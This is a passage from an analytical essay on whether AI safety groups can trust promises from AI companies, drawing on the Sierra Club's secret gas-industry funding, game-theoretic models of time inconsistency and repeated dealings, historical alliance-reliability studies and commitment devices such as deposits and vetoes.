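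They claim that AI systems already in use by 2022, long before any superintelligence, act as risk factors. In one pathway, social media companies tune their systems to hold people's attention, which favours angry and divisive material. Polarised voters then elect representatives who won't compromise, so the legislature can't pass laws, including laws about existential risks. A misinformed public that distrusts its government will also respond badly to a pandemic, because quarantines and vaccination depend on cooperation.

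Another pathway is the power of companies over states. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that as companies gain lobbying power, political decisions get worse, including decisions about catastrophic risks. This pathway is the most directly relevant to an alliance with an AI company, because the ally's support helps make the company powerful.

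They also describe AI surveillance, which could help a repressive government last indefinitely. That would itself be an existential catastrophe. Finally, rivalry between states or companies gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety, and developers may still be cutting corners when somebody builds a system as capable as a human.

The paper proposes a hypothesis but doesn't test it. Its main diagram shows causal links but doesn't estimate their size. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think rivalry between countries may matter most, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they examine, but they call such comparisons speculative. They also leave out ways AI might help people deal with existential risks. They mainly had in mind recommender systems and facial recognition, not the chatbots that American states are now suing over.

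Even so, under the hypothesis, part of any near-term harm that weakens institutions moves from h into a, the existential risk that the support adds. A safety-focused actor who cared only about existential risk would therefore still have to count that part. If the alliance would otherwise reduce existential risk by a net of only 0.01 percentage points, a harm that adds more than 0.01 points by weakening institutions makes the alliance a mistake by the ally's own standard.

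How much the ally's silence matters depends on the harm. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice may injure that patient badly but leave courts and legislatures largely unchanged. A company that spends its profits on weakening regulators may add more to existential risk, even if no identifiable person is hurt this year. It makes more sense to trade away objections to the dangerous advice than to the weakening of regulators, though the advice has more sympathetic victims.

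Present harm can also lower existential risk, if it provokes people into acting. The eight states that sued OpenAI partly over injuries to children also want limits on self-improving models. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Casper argues that laws against discriminatory AI or the misuse of image generators need definitions of harm and ways to get redress, and that the resulting bureaucracy could later delay the release of more dangerous systems. A commenter on the post thought instead that people worried about existential risk should keep their distance from critics of AI bias and become known among AI builders as reliable collaborators and allies.

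Such a reputation may well help an ally gain access. But Casper's route to regulation needs people who complain loudly about present harms, and an ally who has agreed not to complain makes that route harder to follow. If he is right, the ally's silence may prolong a harm and delay the law that the harm could have prompted.

### How an ally loses its independence

A company can capture an ally even when their alliance starts from honest agreement. In 2005 the Sierra Club, the oldest and biggest environmental group in the United States, made climate change its highest priority. It was already running the Beyond Coal campaign to stop new coal-fired power plants. Burning natural gas releases about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same energy, so a gas company was a natural partner.

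From 2007 the Sierra Club took money from people and subsidiaries linked to Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas producers. The club kept the source secret, and TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed the gifts in 2012. It put the total at over $25 million, mostly from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. *Clean Energy*, a statement by the club's later director Michael Brune, puts it at more than $26 million. McClendon's motive was commercial. Marks (2012) reports him telling Chesapeake's annual meeting that gas was in "a market share struggle with coal" and that the club's campaign had stopped 150 new coal plants.

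Meanwhile the club's director, Carl Pope, travelled the country promoting gas, sometimes with McClendon. Local members were fighting the drilling, especially fracking, in which companies pump water and chemicals underground to release gas. Dow Jones' *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma* described the quarrel in 2009, when the gifts were still secret. The New York chapter wanted a ban on most drilling in the state, and a board member in West Virginia complained that the national club made local activists look like extremists. Pope accepted that the 20% of members who lived near drilling would be unhappy. These members bore the alliance's near-term harm and, unlike teenagers who use chatbots, were paying members of the organisation that had made the deal.

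It is hard to say whether the money changed the club's position. Brune says that it came with no strings attached. Other large environmental groups also backed gas as a bridge to cleaner energy, but this is weaker evidence of an honest judgement because some of them may have had the same donor. *Alliance Between Natural Gas Industry, Environmental Groups Fractures* (Eilperin and Mufson, 2012) describes environmental groups that had taken McClendon's money or considered it. The order of events doesn't settle the matter either, because the club's board decided that gas might have a useful role at about the time the first gifts arrived.

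*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern across American regulation by matching donations from large companies' foundations with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a donation, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on, and its comments were closer to the donor's in content. The study compared each donor and recipient with the same pair at other times, so long-standing agreement between them can't explain the result. When a nonprofit that a company had recently funded also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

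Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may fund nonprofits just when the two agree, so that the nonprofits can afford to speak. The second explanation reflects better on the nonprofits, but it requires companies to time their gifts rather precisely. Even then, officials are misinformed, because they mistake a subsidised opinion for an independent one.

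A company can capture a movement without changing anyone's mind, by funding the work it likes so that work grows. Chesapeake's money went to the campaign against coal, not to the chapters fighting gas wells. If this continues long enough, the people who agree with the donor have the staff and the public platform, and the others look like a fringe.

Brune became director of the Sierra Club in March 2010, after working at the Rainforest Action Network, a much more confrontational group. In August he persuaded the board to refuse gas money. He says this meant turning down another $30 million that the donors had promised verbally, which he compares to a quarter of the club's yearly budget, and the club had to cut staff. Chesapeake says the two sides agreed to end the donations. Brune later wrote that the club's view of gas had already changed by the time he arrived, but in September 2010 its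 chairman was still calling gas a flawed but necessary transition fuel. The chairman said the club refused the money so that nobody could question its independence.

The Sierra Club kept its funding from Chesapeake Energy secret even after the funding ended. In early 2012, two activists in West Virginia asked Brune whether the club had taken Chesapeake's money. He replied that it did not and would not, which was true by then but left out the earlier gifts. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) printed the exchange in the same week that TIME revealed the gifts. Russell's *The Sierra Club Is Not A Fan of Natural Gas Development* (2012) reports that by May the club was running a campaign called Beyond Gas.

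The money may have done a great deal of good, if it really helped to stop so many coal plants. But Pope's argument for gas was useful to the public only if it came from an environmentalist with nothing to gain. Once the gifts became public, nobody, probably including Pope, could tell how much of the argument was his own judgement.

### Money from AI company shares

Much larger sums may soon reach AI safety groups. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht expects many employees of the leading AI developers to become very rich when their companies go public. Many of them care deeply about AI safety and may spend the money on politics. Leicht worries mainly that only a handful of organisations in Washington are ready to receive it, so it will all back one strategy and provoke a backlash. He doesn't argue that these donors will capture the movement, but the situation he describes is a reason to ask whether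 they might.

Share wealth has one advantage over Chesapeake's gifts, because once an employee has sold her shares, the company can't take the money back, even if she spends it campaigning against the company. Until she sells, though, her wealth depends on the share price. If she holds $100 million in shares and plans to give it all away, a law that forces a long pause and cuts the share price by 30% would cost her causes $30 million. She could be entirely unselfish and still persuade herself that a well-funded safety movement is worth more than the pause.

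The groups she funds may own no shares, but they hope for another grant. If a few donors pay for a few groups, a group that offends one donor has nowhere else to go for money. To avoid a backlash, Leicht wants many separate organisations with different views and backers. This would also make capture harder.

Defenders of such funding reply that these donors pay for opposition to their own industry. Leicht found that some of the donors want to lock down the labs and keep the most advanced models mostly inside them, while others think the government should nationalise the companies. But these opinions don't show what the donors fund. A better example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that fought the industry on federal preemption despite its connection to the Anthropic-backed Public First. It ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, because a draft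 AI bill she had co-written included the preemption that the industry had long wanted.

But a donor can oppose the industry without opposing the company that made her rich. A shareholder in Anthropic or OpenAI may profit from funding a campaign against the other company. A rule that burdens every developer may help whichever one is ahead. Even a ban on releasing the newest models would leave the companies free to use them internally. Groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic or OpenAI would show their independence better by criticising that company by name and backing laws that would end its lead.

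Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill when it leaked. Whether this is evidence against capture depends on which of them relied on money from Anthropic shares. Bertrand and colleagues note that disclosure can reduce the damage from hidden funding. Here it would have to cover the donors' shareholdings as well as their gifts.

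## Why a promise about a future crisis is hard to keep

A safety group can guard its independence, disclose every gift and still find in a crisis that the company won't help. The company's leaders may have meant their promise when they wanted support, but years later see nothing to gain by keeping it. This is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to do later what it promises now, even though it would gain if others believed the promise.

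### Paying first

The promise is hard to keep because the company gets its benefit before it has to help. In an invented example, a safety group's support leaves the group 5 points worse off and a company 12 points better off. Years later, helping at the critical moment would leave the company 10 points worse off and the group 50 points better off. If both deliver, the company gains 2 points overall and the group gains 45, so both prefer the deal to no deal. But by the critical moment the company already has its 12 points and would keep only 2 of them if it helped, so it refuses, and the group has lost 5. A group that foresees this won't give its support, and both miss a deal that would have benefited them. Even a selfish company may therefore want a way to bind itself to its promise.

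Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the start stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if everything has gone as expected. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the money, and people who expect this will build. The announcement fails even though the government meant it and its goals haven't changed.

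An AI company could likewise have the same values in 2036 as in 2026 and still break its promise. Sincerity helps only if the leaders care enough about keeping their word. In the invented example, a chief executive who counted breaking the promise as a loss of more than 10 would keep it. Such people exist, but an ally has to know that this chief executive is one of them and will still be in charge when the crisis comes.

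A company can also demand further concessions in return for keeping its promise. The economist Oliver Williamson studied investments that are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Before making such an investment, a buyer or seller can choose among many partners. Afterwards, leaving would mean losing much of the investment's value, and the partner can use this to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a safety group spends three years building tests that fit one company's models. The tests are worth 10 to the group with the company's cooperation and 2 without it. The company can then ask for concessions worth almost 8, such as silence about a lawsuit or support for a weak bill, and the group will still do better by agreeing than by leaving.

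Hold-up can also work against the company. If it has recruited hundreds of researchers through its reputation for safety, they can threaten to leave when it needs them most. The staff backlash over Greg Brockman's political donation showed some of this power.

### When repeated dealings keep a promise

People who can't take each other to court often keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Game theorists have worked out when this expectation is enough.

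Suppose a company and its ally deal once a year. Each can cooperate, or defect by taking what the other gives and giving nothing back. In an ordinary year the company gets R if both cooperate and T, which is larger, if it defects alone. Once it has defected, both sides defect every year, and the company gets only P, which is less than R. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts the relationship will last another year.

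Now let the stakes this year be s times those of an ordinary year, while later years are ordinary. If the company goes on cooperating, it gets

sR + δR + δ²R + … = sR + δR/(1 − δ)

If it defects, it gets

sT + δP/(1 − δ)

It does at least as well by cooperating if

s(T − R) ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

The left side is what the company gains by breaking its promise now, and the right side is the value of the future cooperation it would lose.

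With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition becomes s ≤ δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the company keeps its promise as long as the stakes are no more than nine times the usual. At nine times, it would gain 18 by defecting and lose 18 later. At ten times, it would gain 20 and still lose only 18, so it defects. At δ = 0.5, it keeps its promise only up to s = 1, the stakes in an ordinary year.

A company's record in quiet years therefore tells an ally little about what it will do in a crisis. A company with δ = 0.9 and one with δ = 0.99 will both keep every promise when the stakes are five times the usual, so after a quiet decade their records will be identical. At ten times the usual stakes, the first will break its promise, while the second would keep its promise until the stakes were 99 times the usual.

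The condition also assumes that the ally will punish a broken promise. The ally may instead forgive the company, deciding that one that helps a little is still better than one that has become an enemy. If there is an even chance that the ally forgives at once, the company's expected loss is halved, and at δ = 0.9 the promise holds only up to 4.5 times the usual stakes. States seem to punish each other for broken promises to some extent. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites a finding by the political scientist Douglas Gibler that leaders who violated earlier agreements should be less likely to form alliances later. Safety-focused actors have fewer possible partners than states, so they may find punishment harder.

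### Temptation peaks with the stakes

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner applied this reasoning to firms that tacitly keep their prices high. They argued that these firms find it hardest to cooperate when business is good, because a firm that undercuts the others during a boom wins unusually many customers, and the others punish it only later, when sales are back to normal. An AI company's equivalent of a boom is when its newest model is worth the most, which is also when safety-focused allies are most likely to ask it to wait.

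An AI crisis may be worse than a boom because it can also lower δ. Cement firms expect to be selling cement next year, but a company that thinks it is about to build superintelligence may doubt that its relations with a few safety groups will matter afterwards. Suppose a company with δ = 0.9 comes to believe there is only an even chance that it will deal with its allies again. Its δ falls to 0.45, and its limit drops from nine times the usual stakes to about 0.8 times. It would then break a promise even at the usual stakes, and in a crisis the stakes would be much higher.

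But in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can keep cooperating in a boom by agreeing on a somewhat lower price, which makes undercutting less tempting. A safety-focused ally could similarly ask for less. At δ = 0.9 and fifty times the usual stakes, the company would gain 100 by defecting and lose 18 later. If the temptation shrinks in proportion to the request, the company would still grant 18% of what it had promised. So an ally who expected a six-month pause might get about one month. That could be worth having, or it could be far too short to make a dangerous model safe.

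This pessimism depends on assumptions that may be false. One is Rotemberg and Saloner's assumption that a boom this year has no bearing on demand next year. If a critical moment is instead the first of many with equally high stakes, s multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels out. With the payoffs above, the company then keeps its promise however high the stakes, as long as δ is at least 0.5. Critical moments could repeat in this way if AI models reach dangerous capabilities one by one and developers have to show restraint each time, but not if a single decision permanently settles who leads.

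The crisis may also raise the company's own losses. The heads of several AI companies say that the technology could kill everyone, which would include them. Let L be the loss that defecting brings on the company itself, per unit of stakes. The condition becomes

s(T − R − L) ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

With L = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit doubles from 9 to 18. With L = 2, the company gains nothing by defecting, so its promise is self-enforcing, meaning that keeping it is in the company's interest at the time.

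This is the best reason for optimism about AI companies, but L includes only the losses that the company's restraint would prevent. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model a month later, L is close to zero. L also depends on what the leaders believe when they decide. People who have spent years and billions of dollars on a model will be inclined to think it is safe enough. An ally who says the company would never risk its own destruction is assuming that its leaders will see the danger and believe that stopping can avert it.

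The ally's leverage may also rise with the stakes. If researchers can walk out the day the company breaks its promise, and it can't run the new model properly without them, T falls immediately. The company then doesn't need to care about the distant future to keep its promise.

### A partner that grows stronger

In the discussion so far, the payoffs have changed only because the stakes did. Over a decade, the balance of power between the partners can also change, and the one that gains power may no longer accept the old terms.

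James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight even though war destroys things they could have shared, which should make both sides prefer a peaceful bargain. Part of his explanation is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its weaker neighbour may attack now, while it still has a chance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large and rapid shifts in power can make any peaceful bargain break down in this way.

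The same arithmetic applies to a safety campaign against a company. Suppose they disagree over something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If the safety side campaigns for a law now, it can win 60, but the campaign uses up 10, leaving 50. If it waits a year, the company will have grown so much that the safety side can bargain for only 20% of the remaining 90, which is 18. Even if the company gave it all 10 in the first year, its total would be only 28. The company might promise a larger share of the later years, but once it had grown, it would have no reason to keep that promise. So the safety side does better by campaigning now.

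With a slower shift, the two could make a deal. If waiting a year reduced the safety side's share from 60% to 55%, it would get 49.5 over the last nine years, and a concession of just over 0.5 in the first year would make waiting worthwhile. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (2022) finds the same pattern when states form an alliance that threatens a rival. The new alliance takes time to become effective, and the rival could attack before then, but the allies can often prevent this with concessions. In 1990, negotiators offered the Soviet Union concessions, including substantial loans, and it accepted the extension of NATO to East Germany. But if the shift is too big and too fast, no concession is large enough.

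Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) gives the general reason such a promise is hard to keep. It examines why powerful groups and the rest of society so often fail to reach bargains that would benefit both. Contracts work because somebody stronger than the parties enforces them, but when one party is the strongest, it would have to enforce the contract against itself.

AI companies are subject to the law, and voters angry about chatbots' effects on children could make the safety side stronger next year than it is now. A company that expected this would want to settle early, and safety-focused actors could wait. But safety-focused actors who give support now in return for help later usually think AI will soon become vastly more capable. That belief should also lead them to expect the leading companies to gain power quickly, and to worry that those companies will reopen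 the bargain.

### How often states honour their alliances

From theory alone, we would expect few promises to be kept in a crisis. Military alliances are the only large sample for testing this, because states write down what they will do in a war, and we can see whether they do it when one breaks out.

Two early studies, both from 1980, found that states usually did not join their allies in war. According to Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research establishment, Alan Sabrosky found that states joined their allies in about 27% of cases between 1816 and 1965, although a footnote in the review puts his figure at 20%. Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23%.

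These studies counted a state as breaking its promise if it did not fight alongside its ally, even when its treaty did not require it to fight in that war. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some require a state only to stay neutral or consult its partner. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) checked what each treaty required and found that states honoured 74.5% of their alliances between 1816 and the Second World War. They counted a state that had promised only neutrality and stayed neutral as having kept its promise.

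Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used similar rules in a 2018 article but extended the period to 2003. Storm reports that the rate fell to 50% for all alliances and 41% for defence pacts, in which states promise to help each other if attacked. She also gives a figure of 13.95% for defence pacts without naming the years. It evidently covers the period from 1945 onwards, because it equals six cases out of 43, the number she counts for that period. She counts 59 cases before 1945, so these figures imply that states honoured about 61% of defence pacts before 1945 and 14% afterwards.

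The most recent estimate is higher. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) conclude that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two hundred years. They too find a lower rate after the Second World War, especially for alliances with many members, but they attribute the decline among those alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

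Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list, which Storm reprints, shows how much a few cases can matter. The Arab League's treaty appears seven times between 1956 and 2003, each time as violated. The 1956 Sinai war alone adds four violations. In the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. The list also includes a clear betrayal, the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, but a reader who saw only the 14% figure might imagine dozens of separate betrayals.

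The definition of help matters just as much. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted an ally as helping only if it joined the war, by sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. In August 1958, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. The Americans supplied air-to-air missiles that helped Taiwan win air battles, escorted supply boats and landed howitzers able to fire nuclear shells. China declared a ceasefire in October, though it later resumed shelling on odd-numbered days. The list records the American promise as violated. Storm thinks this misses the point of an alliance, and she is right about this case. An AI company could also give enough help without doing everything it had promised. But a looser definition would let token gestures count as help, so someone has to judge whether the help was enough.

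### Which promises come to the test

Attackers choose their targets, so the alliances tested by war in these studies are not a random sample. An attacker who expects an ally to fight will often decide not to attack, and that alliance is then not counted. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets in disputes.

An invented case shows how large the effect could be. Out of 100 alliances, 80 are solid and 20 are shaky. States would honour the solid ones 95% of the time and the shaky ones 20% of the time, so they would honour 80% overall. But attackers test only 4 of the solid alliances and 10 of the shaky ones, and states honour about 41% of those 14. A researcher who studied only the wars would wrongly conclude that alliances usually fail.

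Storm found that wars tested 53% of defence alliances before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards. NATO isn't among the cases. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but this didn't count because the attackers were not a state. Some of the apparent decline since 1945 may therefore reflect which alliances were tested.

Another kind of selection makes promises look more effective than they are. Governments tend to promise what they expect to want to do anyway, and democratic leaders often limit their commitments to circumstances in which they would be willing to fight. A rate of 75% therefore measures how often states did what they had promised. These studies can't measure how often the promise changed what states did, which is what matters to a safety-focused ally, as it did in Ord's moral trades.

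In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds reasons that alliances are burdensome to make, so leaders mostly make ones they expect to keep. When a state breaks its word, either it had little to lose by doing so or something has changed since it signed. Her data on alliances from 1816 to 1944 fit this. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted violations, and major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate their treaties.

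Her finding on major powers should worry anyone allied with a leading AI company, because such a company can also survive the anger of one small partner. Her finding on change is more worrying. OpenAI has changed a great deal since its 2017 grant, and if states are any guide, a promise made before such a change deserves much less trust than one made after it.

Researchers still disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, attributes NATO's reliability to its strategic context and its members' opportunities to go back on promises, rather than to their shared values. Similarly, when safety-focused actors trust a company because its leaders think as they do, that agreement may matter less than whether the company could break its promise without consequences.

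### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described allies' opposite fears of abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and entrapment, when an ally drags its partner into an unwanted conflict. His 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* explains why a state can't easily escape both. Supporting an ally more firmly makes it less likely to desert, but also encourages it to take risks and expect support.

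Safety-focused actors mostly worry about abandonment. According to *Fighting to Be Friends*, this risk is large when partners want different things, and it can discourage them from investing in an alliance that would benefit both. An unreliable ally may be worse than none if a state relies on it and neglects its own defences. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* treats as a puzzle why states ally with unreliable partners, since they mostly want allies to fight better and deter attacks. Having several allies can limit the damage. A funder can spread its money over several groups and companies more easily than a researcher can divide a career.

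Entrapment gets less attention but may do more damage before a crisis comes. A safety group that has vouched for a company has a stake in the company's reputation. When a state sues the company over harm to a teenager, or the company proposes a federal law that would override stronger state laws, the group has to choose between defending conduct it dislikes and risking the help it has counted on for years. The more it fears abandonment, the more often it will defend the company.

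Companies fear the same things from their allies, who might turn on them after a scandal or treat a general promise as a duty to support a pause that would ruin the business. A vague promise protects the company from the second danger. The United States protected itself this way in its treaty with Taiwan, whose leader, Chiang Kai-shek, still hoped to reconquer the mainland. Each country promised only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Storm explains that American officials wanted to deter China without assuring Taiwan that the United States would fight.

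The vagueness that protects a party from entrapment also makes abandonment easier. If a company promises to slow down when the danger is great enough, without naming a test result or a length of time, it can later say that the danger isn't great enough yet. Its allies may even disagree about whether it has broken its word. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* studies how states use precise wording and joint institutions to manage their fears of entrapment and abandonment, and safety-focused actors can use some similar remedies.

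### The alliance against Hitler

In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, and it then sent Germany large amounts of grain and oil. Germany broke the pact by invading on 22 June 1941, while the deliveries were still arriving.

Winston Churchill, a lifelong enemy of communism, offered Britain's help that evening. In July Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to help each other and not to make a separate peace with Germany. The United States soon began sending the Soviet Union supplies, and entered the war in December. None of the three had to trust the others' intentions very far. If one of them had been defeated or made peace, Germany could have turned more of its army against the others, so each helped its allies mainly to protect itself.

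Even so, the help that risked the most lives was slow to arrive. In 1942 Franklin Roosevelt led the Soviet foreign minister to expect a landing in western Europe that year, but the Normandy landing did not come until June 1944. The western Allies had practical reasons for the delay, and they were fighting elsewhere. But for those two years the Soviet army did most of the fighting on land, and Joseph Stalin suspected that his allies preferred it that way.

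Stalin made two promises at Yalta in February 1945 and kept only the first. He promised that the Soviet Union would enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered, in return for territory and rights in East Asia that it could secure only by joining the war. Germany surrendered on 8 May, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann list an offensive pact between the three powers, presumably this one, as honoured. Stalin also agreed to free elections in Poland, but Soviet troops already occupied the country and his allies were not willing to fight him over it. The communists rigged the election in January 1947.

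Stalin kept his promise about Japan because it brought him something at the time, and broke his promise about Poland because keeping it would have meant giving up control of a country he already held. He was no more trustworthy about one than the other. The promise about Japan resembles an AI company's pledge to help when a rival's reckless model threatens everyone, including the company, while the promise about Poland resembles a pledge to give up a commanding lead once the company has one.

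The alliance did not last long after its enemy was defeated. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty in 1942, but the Soviet Union annulled it in 1955, when Britain and the United States were already in NATO. *Why NATO Endures* says that members of earlier alliances often feared each other as much as their enemies, and saw each other as "temporary accomplices and future rivals".

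Some alliances outlast the threat that created them. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia joined forces against Napoleon in 1813 and 1814 and decided to continue their alliance in peacetime, according to 1914-1918-online's *Introduction* to the alliances of nineteenth-century Europe. A safety group and a careful company that unite against a reckless competitor could also stay together, but they would need a new reason once the competitor had fallen behind.

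### How far companies resemble states

Neither states nor AI companies can easily make an equal partner keep its word, and both grow, change leaders and compete with rivals they distrust. But the honoured alliances in these studies were written treaties. Snyder reserved the word "alliance" for such formal agreements and called looser ties "alignments". Most arrangements between safety-focused actors and AI companies are alignments in his sense, so the two-thirds rate that Chiba and colleagues found probably overstates how often they are honoured.

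The low rates at which states have honored their alliances since 1945 may exaggerate how often a company would fail its allies. Generals look for alliances that seem likely to fail, and their choices may partly explain those rates. But a company's weak promises don't make a dangerous capability more likely to appear there first.

Companies are also subject to courts and legislatures, while states mostly aren't. A company can sign a contract that a judge will enforce or permanently hand a power to someone else, and governments can compel it to act against its wishes. Safety-focused actors who rely on a friendly understanding give up this advantage. They end up with no more power to enforce a promise than states have, and without the formal agreement that a treaty provides.

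The promised help also differs from the help promised in a defence pact. A state that honours such a pact usually sends its army against another state's, while an AI company at a critical moment would have to hold back its own most valuable product as its competitors carried on with theirs. The company's leaders would first have to accept that the danger came from something they had built, whereas the Soviet Union needed no persuading in 1941 that Germany was the enemy.

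## What makes a promise of later help credible

Corporations benefit from the legal right to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that this right is the power to make a promise. An AI company needs a similar power if it wants safety-focused actors to believe its promises about a future crisis. It can get that power from a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking a promise harmful to the company or impossible.

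### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so isn't enough, because the seller knows he would go higher. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

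Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this kind of device tying hands. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, for example by promising something publicly so that voters will punish him for going back on it. He can instead sink costs by paying an expense now that he can't recover, such as that of mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused the two.

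A sunk cost can be a costly signal, an act too expensive for a party without the claimed intention to imitate. Suppose two companies want a safety group's support, which is worth $50 million to each. The sincere company also values safety research for its own sake, at $40 million, while the cynical one doesn't value it at all. If the group supports only companies that spend $70 million on such research, the sincere company gains $20 million by spending it and the cynical one would lose $20 million. Only the sincere company therefore spends the money, which lets the group tell them apart.

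Years later, the sincere company could gain $1 billion by breaking its promise. The $70 million it spent showed what it wanted at the time, but that money is gone whether or not the company keeps its promise, so it doesn't affect the decision now. If the company had instead deposited $1.2 billion that it would forfeit by breaking the promise, breaking it would leave the company $200 million worse off, even if its leaders had become cynical.

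Large future gains can also make the signal useless. If the cynical company expects a 10% chance of making $1 billion by winning trust and later betraying it, imitation is worth another $100 million to it. The cynical company then spends the $70 million too, and the group can no longer tell the companies apart. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same problem in examining how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. The paper adds that intentions can change, because new people take over or power changes the people who have it.

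In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that real leaders mostly avoid this because they want the option of staying out of the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to choose later. If companies behave similarly, they will be more willing to offer safety teams and research grants than to offer anything that could stop them in a crisis.

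### Shared interests, courts and vetoes

A promise of later help is most credible when the company will want to keep it anyway. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, describes how markets usually give companies a reason to be careful. Customers pay more for safe products and abandon companies that hurt them. But customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. If one system suddenly put a company years ahead, the company would also have less need to care what customers thought, and its interests could diverge from everyone else's just when the promise mattered most.

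The parties can sometimes create a shared interest. Schelling suggests that if two countries want to keep their forces off an island, they may have to make it useless to both. Similarly, an AI company that plans to wait two months before a training run could rent out its computers for those months, so that starting early would mean breaking contracts with customers. The company would have to know in advance when it will need to wait, and in a crisis it may not know.

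A contract or a law adds an outside enforcer, but it needs terms that a judge can apply, someone entitled to sue, and a penalty large enough to deter a breach. If only the safety group can enforce a contract, the company can offer the group something smaller in return for being released from its promise. Officials who enforce a law are less likely to accept such a deal, but governments can repeal the law. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an executive order in January 2025 revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements.

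Courts may also be too slow, since damages awarded a year after a training run won't stop it. And a company can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $1 trillion and risks causing $10 trillion of damage, it has a financial reason to ignore nine-tenths of the harm.

Industry bodies also seem to work better when a government backs them. Askell and her co-authors compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can impose real penalties.

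A control right lets somebody other than the company's managers decide. In another version of the house sale, the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months, so the agent can't offer more however hard the seller pushes. A veto over a dangerous model works like this only if its holder learns about the danger in time, gains little from going ahead and can't be dismissed by the people the veto restrains. In a crisis, the managers will know most about the model and can choose what to tell the holder. If the danger unfolds over years, they can also wait for a more agreeable holder.

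### Deposits and small steps

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of an American nuclear base in an allied country, fall due later whatever happens. A party incurs reducible costs now but can offset them by keeping its word, as with a refundable deposit. In Quek's experiments, every type made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments measured what people believed and did not test whether anyone kept a promise.

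A deposit binds a company only if it exceeds what the company would gain by breaking its word. It also needs a neutral holder who can recognise a breach without relying on what the company reports. Patell and Guest point out that if powerful AI brought massive economic growth, sums that are large today might look trivial, so the deposit could be too small in a crisis.

The safety side can also hold back some of its support. A funder can pay year by year, and a group can endorse a company for one year at a time. This gives the company a reason to behave well for as long as it wants that support renewed, which may not be long if it is growing quickly.

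When both sides are afraid to go first, they can divide the exchange into small steps. In one of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Whoever pays first risks a million. If they instead take turns paying $10,000 at a time, neither ever risks more than that, and each payment shows that the deal is still worth continuing.

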